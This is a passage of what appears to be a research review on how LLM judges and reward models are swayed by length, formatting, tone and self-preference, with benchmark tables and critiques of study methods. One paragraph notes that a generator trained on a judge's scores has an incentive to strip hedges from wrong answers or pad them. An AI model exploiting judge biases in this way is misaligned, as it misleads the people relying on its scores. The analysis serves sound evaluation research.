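| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The first model in the table had the best overall average in the original study, but its Hard score was only 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. In those subjects, it preferred the more elaborate wrong answer to the plainer correct one about 70% of the time. A high Hard score does not by itself show that a model is good at detecting errors. SOLAR did better on Hard than on Easy, so it favoured plain answers, and its Normal score was lower than Skywork's. The gap between Easy and Hard measures the effect of style, while the Normal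 score is the better guide to error detection.

Reward models have improved greatly since then. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a Hard score of 93.5% for its best model, which has the same 8 billion parameters as the 2024 leader. The paper attributes such gains largely to better preference data. The weakness persists in models trained on older data. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on an earlier Skywork dataset scored only 42.4% on Hard.

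Style seems to matter most when a judge cannot detect the error. Nemotron-340B scores correctness and verbosity separately, which should keep length from affecting the correctness score. Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores clearly separated good answers from bad ones only on the safety questions, where the differences are obvious. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped. When a judge has so little information about correctness, almost any other preference will determine its choice.

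But RM-Bench does not hold content perfectly fixed. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, so on the chat questions a correct answer of about 40 tokens may face a wrong one of over 400 that contains far more information. The step meant to remove only Markdown also removed other text. Correct answers to the safety questions averaged 385 tokens with Markdown and 172 without it.

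Added detail can also strengthen the case for a wrong answer. In one coding question, a function must round halves away from zero. The wrong solution uses Python's built-in rounding, which rounds halves to the nearest even number. The longer versions of this solution add a false claim that the built-in function meets the requirement, which the concise version leaves out. A judge that accepts this claim makes a factual error, which is a different failure from favoring long answers.

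### Doubling the length of the wrong answer

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on general-purpose judges, using the polished and padded versions of JUDGEREVA-STANDARD. A judge got a pair right only if it chose the better answer in both the plain and rewritten versions.

| Judge | Right on plain and polished versions | Right on plain and padded versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.8% | 51.0% |
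| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 85.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.7% | 92.9% |

These figures should be compared with accuracy on the plain pairs, because a judge that misses the error in the plain version fails regardless of the rewriting. They appear to come from a single order, with the better answer first. Llama's 95.0% is higher than its accuracy on the plain pairs averaged over both orders, about 92%, which would be impossible if both orders counted. With the better answer first, every judge was right on at least 88% of the plain pairs. Padding therefore reversed correct verdicts on at least 37% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 26% for GPT-4o.

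Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Its average accuracy was about 95% on the plain pairs and 97% over all three versions, so it did slightly better on the rewritten pairs. LLM judges are therefore not inherently susceptible to padding, at least when the errors are of this kind.

The two tests differed too much to show that length sways judges far more than polish. Padding lengthened only the flawed answer, which gave it an advantage, while polishing appears to have covered both answers and so favored neither. The polish column mainly shows that judges can still find the error in formal prose. A fair comparison would polish only the flawed answer.

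The prompt may also have encouraged the judges to choose padded answers, since they were told to pick the more accurate, complete and reliable one. A judge that missed the error had some reason to consider the longer answer more complete. The judges also could not call a tie, which may explain why GPT-4o did so badly here, although it was neutral about length when ties were allowed.

Padding could also work by giving the judge more text to search for the mistake. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), four newer judges, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, generally became less accurate as outputs got longer on three of six datasets. On one of these three, the judges assessed single outputs for correctness, so they were not choosing between a longer and a shorter answer. On a fourth dataset, some judges did better on longer outputs. Longer outputs may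 come from harder questions, so these results do not establish that length caused the errors.

A tester can separate the two explanations by padding both answers equally. If accuracy falls as much as when only the wrong answer is padded, the extra text is probably hiding the error. If accuracy hardly changes, the drop seen when only the wrong answer is padded comes from the judge favoring the longer answer.

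### What cutting a rewritten answer shows

BiasScope's rewriting aims at many biases at once, so Lai and colleagues checked whether their rewrites were succeeding just by being longer. They used two small judges and pairs from RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models, to compare the usual rewrites, each aimed at a bias from the library, with rewrites made only to be longer. They then cut both kinds to roughly the length of the original wrong answers.

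| Version of the wrong answer | Llama: error rate | Llama: tokens | Mistral: error rate | Mistral: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 183 | 34.7% | 210 |
| Rewritten for various biases | 46.4% | 241 | 54.7% | 276 |
| The same, cut | 27.9% | 170 | 36.1% | 196 |
| Rewritten only for length | 58.5% | 375 | 65.7% | 426 |
| The same, cut | 24.6% | 175 | 29.9% | 199 |

The usual rewrites raised the error rate by about 21 points on average, and cutting them left it 2.2 points above the original rate. The length-only rewrites raised it by 32 points, and cutting them brought it to about 2.5 points below the original rate. Lai and colleagues conclude that length was not the key to the increase. They argue that if it had been, cutting would have brought the error rate back to the original or below for both kinds of rewrite, but it stayed higher for the usual rewrites.

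The same numbers support nearly the opposite conclusion. Cutting the text removed about nine-tenths of the increase, which suggests that the extra length, or something in the extra text, caused most of it. The remaining 2.2 points show at most that the rewrites had some effect besides length, not that this effect was the main one.

Neither reading is secure, because cutting an answer changes more than its length. It removes the end, which may contain the conclusion, and judges may reject the answer for being unfinished. Lai and colleagues avoided cutting JudgeBench answers because they thought it could seriously disturb the judge. The error rate for the length-only rewrites fell below the original rate, which suggests that the cut itself lowered it. If so, the 2.2 points understate what the other changes contributed. The amount can't be worked out from the length-only rewrites, because they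 lost over half their text, while the usual rewrites lost about 30%.

Shortening the answers may also have removed the material that appealed to the judge. If the teacher model ended an answer with an impressive remark, the cut would delete that remark along with the extra words, and the fall in errors would look like an effect of length.

One comparison in the table favours Lai and colleagues. With Llama as the judge, the usual rewrites added 58 tokens and 21.5 points of error, while the length-only rewrites added 192 tokens and 33.6 points, so the usual rewrites added more error per extra token. But the first 50 extra tokens may matter more than the next 150. A better control would make the length-only rewrites about 30% longer than the originals, like the usual ones, and leave both uncut.

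### Tone, authority and formatting

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested surface features one at a time. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts with pairs of responses that people have compared. For each feature, Gemini 2.0 Flash added the feature to the worse response and removed or weakened it in the better one, changing as little else as possible. This is a demanding test because both changes push a biased judge toward the worse response.

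They distinguish bias from error in judgment. A judge that misses a miscalculation because it cannot do the arithmetic makes an error, while a judge that changes its verdict when only the tone changes shows a bias. They therefore measure the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting. The table gives this share for five general-purpose judges and one reward model.

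| Judge | Length | Formatting | Assertive tone | Cited authority | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% |

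Length and formatting swayed these judges more than a confident tone or cited authorities did. For every judge in the table except GPT-3.5-Turbo, a confident tone reversed at most 12% of correct verdicts and a cited authority at most 11%.

Even these figures overstate the effect, because some verdicts would change after any rewriting. When a judge's verdict on a pair is unstable, a slight change in wording may reverse it, and a measure that starts only from correct verdicts counts every such reversal as harm. Zhou and colleagues also report changes from wrong to right, but only for all 12 of their bias types combined, which include answer order and mentions of gender or race. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 of 4,504 items and from wrong to right on 291, so its accuracy fell by only two points, from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5-Turbo went from right to wrong on 1,087 items and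 from wrong to right on only 118, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%.

The researchers' filtering may hide some of the bias. They kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice still matched the original human preference. This removed pairs whose real quality had changed, but also any pair in which the new style had misled Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 500 pairs sampled for each feature, 291 remained for length and 304 for formatting. The remaining pairs exclude those most likely to mislead a strong judge, which is the reverse of adversarial filtering.

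A judge that prefers confident answers can also penalize honest doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added a short expression of uncertainty to the start of otherwise identical answers and scored them with five reward models. When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models significantly preferred the one stated without doubt.

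### Explanations written for wrong answers

A writer can make a wrong answer convincing through the choice of facts as well as through surface features. In an early study of this, *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) took 500 multiple-choice questions about common sense, picked the second-best option for each, and had models argue that it was correct. Human raters scored how convincing the option was, as 1, 3 or 5, before and after they read the explanation.

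GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53. Claude's raised it from 3.66 to 3.72 and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 3.74 to 3.84. All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large. This does not show that GPT-4 was the most persuasive, because its raters started 0.7 to 0.8 points below the others and so had more room to raise their ratings. Raters gave their first rating before they saw an explanation, so those starting ratings should not depend on which model wrote it.

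The options were also chosen to be only slightly worse than the correct ones, and common-sense questions often have more than one defensible answer. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a fair argument for a reasonable option. The study had no comparison in which raters read a neutral text or simply rated the option twice.

The raters also gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. If they were right, the explanations mostly used true statements to argue for the wrong option. A second model, GPT-4 Turbo, found selective evidence in 79% of a sample of these explanations and an unusually confident tone in 38%, but it rarely found appeals to authority. Ajwani and colleagues did not test which of these features changed anyone's mind, or whether explanations of correct answers contain them just as often.

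Three open models repeated the ratings, with mixed results. On the common-sense questions, Vicuna-33B's average rose from 1.64 to 3.01 and WizardLM-70B's from 3.35 to 3.70, while Mixtral-8x7B's did not rise. These averages are weak evidence, because the models sometimes gave nearly everything the middle score. The published averages are also the same for all three explainers, which would be very unlikely if the models had rated three different sets of explanations.

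A judge that checks only whether each sentence is true will accept an argument that is accurate but selective. To catch it, the judge has to consider what the argument leaves out, such as the case for another option. Removing formatting or shortening the text would not expose the omission.

### When a preference for style is an error

Defenders of LLM judges can argue that presentation is part of quality. A clear layout helps a reader follow a recipe, and a longer answer may contain something the reader needs. If two answers are equally correct, a judge may reasonably choose the clearer one. Some of the reversals on JudgeBiasBench may therefore be fair. Its labels record which response people preferred, and if they preferred a response partly for its layout, removing the layout made it worse.

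This defence fails when only one of the two answers is correct and the task is to find it, because good layout can't make up for a wrong dose or a false proof. According to Fein and colleagues, a capable judge should rank a correct answer stated directly first, then a correct answer with a hedge, then a wrong answer with a hedge, and a wrong answer stated directly last. The judge should therefore prefer the more confident of two correct answers and the less confident of two wrong ones, and ignore confidence when only one answer is correct.

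A second defence is that style can be evidence of correctness. A judge that cannot solve a problem may do better by trusting the more careful-looking answer than by guessing. The benefit depends on how strongly style and correctness are related, and for tone the relation is weak. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong.

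Suppose a judge compares a right answer with a wrong one, each hedged independently at these rates. In about 70% of pairs, both answers are hedged or neither is, so tone does not help. In the other 30%, the unhedged answer is right 72% of the time. A judge with no other information could pick the unhedged answer in those pairs and guess in the rest. It would be right in about 57% of all pairs, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing every time.

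A judge that has read the answers should give tone only a small weight. If it puts the hedged answer's chance of being correct at 90% based on content alone, and tone is independent evidence, the hedging should lower that to about 77%. The judge should still choose the hedged answer.

The relation between style and quality also holds only for generators that have not learned to exploit it. A model trained on a judge's scores has an incentive to remove hedges from its wrong answers, which takes only a few deleted words. Length and formatting are just as easy to add. A style preference that was reasonable for one generator's answers can therefore cause systematic errors when the judge scores another's.

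Training a judge to dislike these features can also backfire. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models, trained on data meant to eliminate the preference for long answers, had acquired the opposite bias. They gave the models a wrong solution to a school maths problem and two correct ones, one of ordinary length and one of nearly 480 words. The newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was long, so some concise wrong solutions beat wordy correct ones.

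## Which judges are fooled, and by which errors

Style sways judges most when they cannot detect the error, and judges differ widely in which errors they can detect. The most obvious reason is that only some of them can solve the problem themselves.

### Solving a problem and judging an answer to it

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 11 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, solve problems and judge answers. Each model answered maths, general-knowledge and coding questions, then chose between its own answer and another model's. On pairs with exactly one correct answer, the models that solved more problems also chose correctly more often, with correlations of 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for general knowledge and 0.90 for coding.

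Much of this correlation could arise without any judging ability, because one of the two answers was always the judge's own. If the other model is right half the time, regardless of whether the judge is right, a judge that always picks its own answer scores exactly as well at judging as at solving.

Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this problem because each of their judges marked answers from all 15 models. They averaged each judge's true positive and true negative rates, so that guessing would score 50%. This average also rose with solving ability, but how much it rose depended on how hard the problems were.

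On medium problems, which the models solved in 40 to 50% of attempts, judging scores rose steadily with solving ability (a correlation above 0.9). On hard maths problems, with success rates of 10 to 30%, judging scores levelled off at about 65%. On hard knowledge and reasoning questions, they hardly rose. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group of hard maths problems and Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40%, but both scored about 70% as judges.

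Zhou and colleagues conclude that a judge needs a high level of solving ability before it can judge hard problems reliably. This is plausible, but the contrast with medium problems is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Solving and judging were most strongly correlated on medium problems, yet even there, among the better models, a large gain in solving brought only a small gain in judging. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of medium problems and scored about 75% as a judge, while a model that solved about 50% scored about 70%.

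The levelling-off may also reflect the models available. No judge in the study could reliably solve the hard problems, so the results do not show how well a judge with that ability would perform. GPT-5 caught many more wrong steps in Hard2Verify's competition proofs than Qwen2.5-72B, so a much stronger judge can do far better on difficult material.

On the hardest reasoning questions, some judges scored below 50%. This can happen when a judge works out its own answer and accepts only answers that match it. If its own answer is always wrong, it rejects every correct answer. With three options, it also accepts about half of the wrong answers, because they match its own mistake, so its average score is 25%. With ten options, fewer wrong answers match, and the same judge would score 44%.

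This habit explains only some of GPT-4o's rejections of correct answers on hard problems. In about 60% of these rejections, GPT-4.1-mini found no mistake in GPT-4o's own solution, even though GPT-4.1-mini was told to count any statement about what was true as a partial solution.

Being able to solve a problem does not guarantee good judging either. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest maths problems, but their scores as judges differed by about 10 points. The smaller model could find the right answer and still miss a mistake in another answer, as Qwen2.5-72B did in the example with the two primes.

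A team can gain little by paying for a stronger judge. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter maths answers, GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and when strong models had generated the answers. In those cases, filtering with either judge raised accuracy by at most about 10 points. GPT-4o is now a weak judge, so the comparison shows where a moderately better judge adds little, but not how much the best current judges could add.

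### What longer reasoning changes

The two judges that reasoned at length, versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, caught more errors on easier problems than on harder ones. The ordinary judges did not, probably because they often read an answer without working through the problem. A reasoning judge does work through it, which helps most when its own solution is likely to be right.

Longer reasoning still helps newer judges, raising GPT-5.6's accuracy on JudgeBench by almost nine points in Subramanian's tests. But it does not remove the basic difficulty of judging hard problems, on which both Qwen3 judges still rejected more correct answers.

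### Facts are harder to check than reasoning

A judge can redo a calculation, but it cannot work out whether a statistic was invented. Results from JUDGEREVA-STANDARD, Li and colleagues' benchmark of planted errors, are consistent with this difference. The table shows how often each judge picked the sound answer in the plain pairs, averaged over both answer orders, with 523 pairs for each type of error.

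| Judge | Fabricated fact | Reversed relationship | Overclaim | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 88% | 94% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 93% | 97% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 86% |

The judges differed by 30 points in catching fabricated facts, far more than for any other error. These were also the errors that became hardest to catch when Claude Sonnet 4.5, rather than GPT-4o, wrote them. A team whose generator invents references or figures therefore has the most to gain from a more knowledgeable judge. The judges hardly differed on overclaims, since every one caught at least 94% of them.

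On JudgeBench, where the wrong answers contain natural errors, the strongest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right on 93.5% of the reasoning pairs and 84.8% of the knowledge pairs. On JudgeBench-Pro, where the wrong answers are more attractive, its score stayed at about 94% on reasoning but fell to 67% on knowledge. Doubao-Seed-1.6 also made most of its JudgeBench-Pro errors on knowledge questions. Attractive writing had little effect on these judges when they could check the reasoning themselves.

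Other judges lacked this protection. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the second-best judge on the planted errors, but its scores fell from 73% on knowledge and 70% on reasoning on the original JudgeBench pairs to about 30% and 24% on JudgeBench-Pro, both well below chance. Adversarial filtering accounts for some of the fall, but all seven judges faced the same filtered set. A judge that reads short explanations carefully may therefore still be easy to mislead on problems it cannot solve.

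### Omitted conditions

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest or joint-highest score on each of the first three types of error, but the lowest on omissions, at 86%. Every other judge scored at least 6 points higher on omissions. That gap is unlikely to be chance, since the sampling error on Sonnet's score with 523 pairs is about 3 points either way. Dropping the pairs with the least subtle errors did not change its score.

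The gap looks larger on the 139 harder pairs of Hard-Constructed. The column for reversed relationships and overclaims can be calculated from the other published figures.

| Judge | All errors | Fabricated facts | Reversed relationships and overclaims | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 80.8% | 90.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 71.8% | 87.1% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 66.7% | 87.9% | 38.3% |
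| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1% | 76.9% | 82.1% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3% | 56.4% | 80.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 42.3% | 79.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 26.9% | 64.3% | 51.7% |

Only 30 of these pairs contain omissions. Each judge saw them in both orders, giving 60 verdicts per judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 22 and Llama-3.3-70B in 34. Their 95% intervals overlap (23 to 52% and 42 to 72%), so there is not enough evidence here to conclude that Llama is better at noticing omissions. Llama's interval also includes 50%, the average score from guessing.

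Despite the small sample, the differences between error types within each strong judge are reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81% on fabricated facts and 91% on the two middle types, so its weakness on the omission pairs is too large to be chance. Its deficit against the other judges is also reliable, because it was measured on the full set of 523 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 on omissions is not reliable. It was 11 points ahead on the subset of pairs that at least one judge had missed, but 3 points behind on Hard-Constructed.

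Omissions may be difficult for LLM judges to detect because every sentence in the answer can still be true. A judge can flag a wrong drug name that appears in the answer, but if the answer doesn't say which patients the drug is unsafe for, the judge has to recognize that this information is missing.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because not every judge did worst on omissions. GPT-4o-mini did best on them in the full set, at 95%, and Llama did almost as well on them as on overclaims. Pairwise judging probably makes omissions easier to catch, because the missing condition appears in the other answer. A judge that prefers the fuller answer will be right without understanding why the condition matters. The prompt encouraged this preference by asking for the more complete answer, and deleting a condition usually also shortens the answer.

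The judges that padding misled most also tended to be the most accurate on omissions, with a rank correlation of −0.75 between omission accuracy and resistance to padding. A preference for longer answers would produce this pattern, since it hurts when the wrong answer is padded and helps when the wrong answer has lost a sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which padding hardly affected, would get the least help from it on omissions. The correlation is suggestive at most, because there are only seven judges and six of them are within about 3 points of one another on omissions.

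The judges' explanations are more direct evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 78 of them for not naming the planted error. Judging by the sample that a person later reviewed, about 30 of those concerned omissions, about 27 concerned overclaims, and only about 7 concerned fabricated facts. The reviewer overruled six of the rejections on omissions, but omissions still far outnumbered fabrications. Overclaims also involve a deletion, since the writer removes a hedge. Judges thus often picked the fuller or more careful answer without identifying what the other one lacked.

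Hard-Constructed removes this help by adding true statements to the answer with the omission, so that it doesn't look thin. The minor flaw added to the better answer may then be the only visible mistake in the pair. A judge that is good at finding false statements will notice that flaw and choose the wrong answer, while a judge that notices neither fault will score about 50%. This would explain why the four best judges on the subset scored between 33 and 38% on omissions and GPT-4o-mini scored 52%. GPT-4o does not fit this explanation, because it was poor at finding fabricated facts but still scored below 50% on omissions.

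A cleaner test would leave the better answer intact and only match the two answers for length. Another test would show the judge the incomplete answer alone, as pointwise judging does. An omission should be much harder to notice without a fuller answer beside it. The open judge that accepted a competition proof with a missing case saw that proof alone. None of the seven judges here is a current frontier model, so a team that relies on a newer model to judge medical or legal answers would need to run the omission test itself to find out whether the weakness remains.

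### Flaws that models were asked to write

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could recognise flawed arguments they had written on request. In one test, a model had to answer a question correctly but support the answer with wrong reasoning. The same model then saw the result in a fresh prompt and had to say whether the answer was correct and the reasoning wrong.

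The scores below measure how often the second response agreed with the original request, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the model had to write | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, sound reasoning | 0.66 |
| Correct answer, wrong reasoning | 0.58 |
| Wrong answer, wrong reasoning | 0.79 |
| Correct answer, incomplete reasoning | −0.08 |

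Models usually recognised wrong reasoning but not incomplete reasoning. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −0.08 means the models agreed with the original request about 46% of the time. This seems to strongly support the idea that judges overlook what is missing, especially as the model saw only one answer.

But the low score may have another cause, because the instructions illustrate incomplete reasoning with an example that is complete. The example question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the supposedly incomplete reason for choosing 11 is that it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. This reason rules out the other three options and also proves that 11 is prime, since every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3. A model that followed this example would write adequate reasoning and then correctly deny that it was incomplete.

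A low score on this test can mean that the model judged poorly or that it did not write the flawed answer requested. GPT-4o scored 1.00 on correct answers with wrong reasoning, while GPT-5 scored −0.05. GPT-5 may have failed to recognise its own bad arguments, or it may have written better arguments than the prompt asked for. To find out which, a person would have to check whether each requested flaw is present. A habit of saying "yes" would also affect the scores, because "yes" was the consistent reply in all four tests. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate such a habit from real consistency.

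Across 440 combinations of model and medical concept, the more consistent models repeated more mistakes from a set confirmed by doctors, even after allowing for the models' scores on a medical exam. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but it came from differences between only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it.

Much of the association depended on the test of incomplete reasoning. Mancoridis and Hitzig connect this to medical advice that is broadly right but omits a warning, and they say the test shows whether a model endorses its own under-specified reasoning. But a model earns credit on the test for calling its reasoning incomplete. The association therefore remains unexplained, though it shows that a model's agreement with its own earlier work is poor evidence that the work is right.

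### Favouritism and shared ignorance

Judges often prefer their own wrong answers to other models' correct ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, when only the other model was right, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on 86% of maths pairs and 73% of general-knowledge pairs. More capable judges generally made this error on a larger share of such pairs, although they also gave fewer wrong answers.

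A judge may prefer its own wrong answer because it recognises the writing or finds it familiar. Or it may be repeating the error it made when it answered the question, in which case it would favour the same wrong answer from any author. Hiding the author's style might reduce the first problem but would not fix the second.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that a model's preference for its own text rose in proportion to its ability to recognise that text. But judges also make mistakes about text they did not write, and unless researchers compare error rates on both kinds of text, they can easily count general mistakes as self-preference.

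Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, supplied the comparison. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's, and measured the probability that the judge would choose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an inferior answer from a third model to the same question. If s(own) and s(other) are the probabilities that the judge chooses each inferior answer over the reference model's, then:

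favouritism = s(own) − s(other)

On general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.3-70B chose its own wrong answers with a probability of 65% and other models' wrong answers with a probability of 42%, so its measured favouritism is 23 points. On maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B was 5 points more likely to choose other models' wrong answers than its own. When the researchers repeated the summarisation experiments from the 2024 study, GPT-4 chose its own inferior news summaries less often than other models', by 18 points on one dataset and 23 on another.

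Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. But the 10.4% is an average of percentage changes, in which judges that favoured other models' errors count as reductions of more than 100% and offset the judges that did favour themselves. The share that remained was not negligible in some of the larger judges. On general knowledge, it was about 36% for Llama-3.3-70B and 31% for Qwen2.5-72B.

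Some of the remaining preference might still come from the judge failing to recognize its own mistake. If the judge's wrong answer was 12 and the third model's was 15, the judge could prefer 12 because it mistakes 12 for the correct answer. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only third-party answers that made the same mistake as the judge. The results were similar but less precise, which suggests that at least part of the remaining preference is for the judge's own way of writing.

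The two studies disagree about whether reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and least often when they reasoned at length. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects after applying their control, and Qwen judges showed more favouritism when told to reason step by step. The disagreement is partly because the studies measure different things. Reasoning can correct a false belief, which would reduce how often judges chose their own wrong answers without affecting favouritism. Chen and colleagues' long-reasoning judges were also separately trained models, so their improvement may come partly from that training.

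### Planted contradictions and a model's own mistakes

A tester can separate the two causes by planting an error that the generator would not have made on its own. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) did this with systems that answer questions from supplied documents. The researchers hid one contradiction in a document, had models answer from the altered version, and gave the judges the original. The model that wrote each answer judged it, and so did other models. Across 275 cases, judges that had written the answer caught the planted contradiction about as often as judges that had not.

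The judge had no reason to share this mistake, because it came from the altered document and the judge could see the correct text. Only favouritism could have made the judge more lenient towards its own answer, and it showed almost none. In *Verification Mirage*, by contrast, the models misread medical images themselves, and every judge was more likely to accept errors it had made itself. We would expect this difference if judges accept their own errors because they lack the knowledge to spot them, but the tasks and models also differed between the two studies.

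*Eval-Pair Matrix* reports that when an answer avoided the planted contradiction, the model that wrote it was less likely than other judges to flag an error. People reviewed a selection of the other judges' flags, which had looked like false alarms, and found other real errors, wrong labels and unclear cases, but no false alarms. The models may therefore have missed some unplanned mistakes in their own answers.

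In Hard2Verify, GPT-5 caught more of its own errors than of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so judges do not always miss more errors when they grade their own work. How hard the errors are to spot can matter more than whether the judge made them.

### Related models

There is less evidence on whether judges favor models from their own developer. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of how AI companions use memory, two judges from different developers rated 400 answers from 1 to 5. The gap between their ratings shifted by 0.27 points on answers from GPT models and by 0.18 points in the opposite direction on answers from Claude models, so each judge rated its own developer's models relatively higher. Two judges are too few to tell which one was biased, or whether they just had different standards for style.

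In Li and colleagues' check of explanations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead appeared too strict with judges from its own family. In the reviewed sample, the human reviewer disagreed with six of its 13 rejections of Claude judges' explanations, but with only four of its 65 rejections of other judges' explanations. With so few cases and only one reviewer, this result is not conclusive.

Correlated mistakes are a more general risk than a judge's bias toward its own developer's models, because unrelated models can learn the same falsehood from similar training data. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) paired judges such as Gemma-2-27B with dozens of models. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite it as one of the studies showing that leading models often make highly correlated mistakes.

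A judge's overall accuracy does not show how many of a generator's wrong answers it will accept. Suppose a judge gets 20% of problems wrong and accepts only answers that match its own. If its mistakes are independent of the generator's, it will accept at most 20% of the generator's wrong answers. But if the two models tend to get the same problems wrong, the judge might get 60% of the generator's missed problems wrong, and reach the same wrong answer in two-thirds of those cases. It would then accept 40% of the generator's wrong answers, while still getting only 20% of all problems wrong.

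A tester can check for this overlap before choosing a judge by having the candidate answer the test questions without seeing the generator's answers, then counting how often both models give the same wrong answer. A judge from another family is a better choice only if it shares fewer wrong answers with the generator.

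## Defences at the time of judging: references, rubrics, second judges and debate

A team often cannot retrain its judge, because another company owns the model or because nobody has labelled enough data. The team can still change what the judge sees, ask it narrower questions, add more judges or check some answers with a stronger method. Each defence catches some errors and misses others, and most can introduce new ones.

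### Giving the judge a correct answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how much a reference answer helps an LLM judge. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

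Five of the six models then judged pairs of answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person. In every case they could reason before giving a verdict. The table shows their agreement with the experts (kappa) on pairs with exactly one correct answer.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own answer | Human answer | Could not answer: no reference | Own answer | Human answer |
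|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it could not answer itself. The human reference removed most of that difference. Even the small Qwen model could judge better with a reference than GPT-4o without one.

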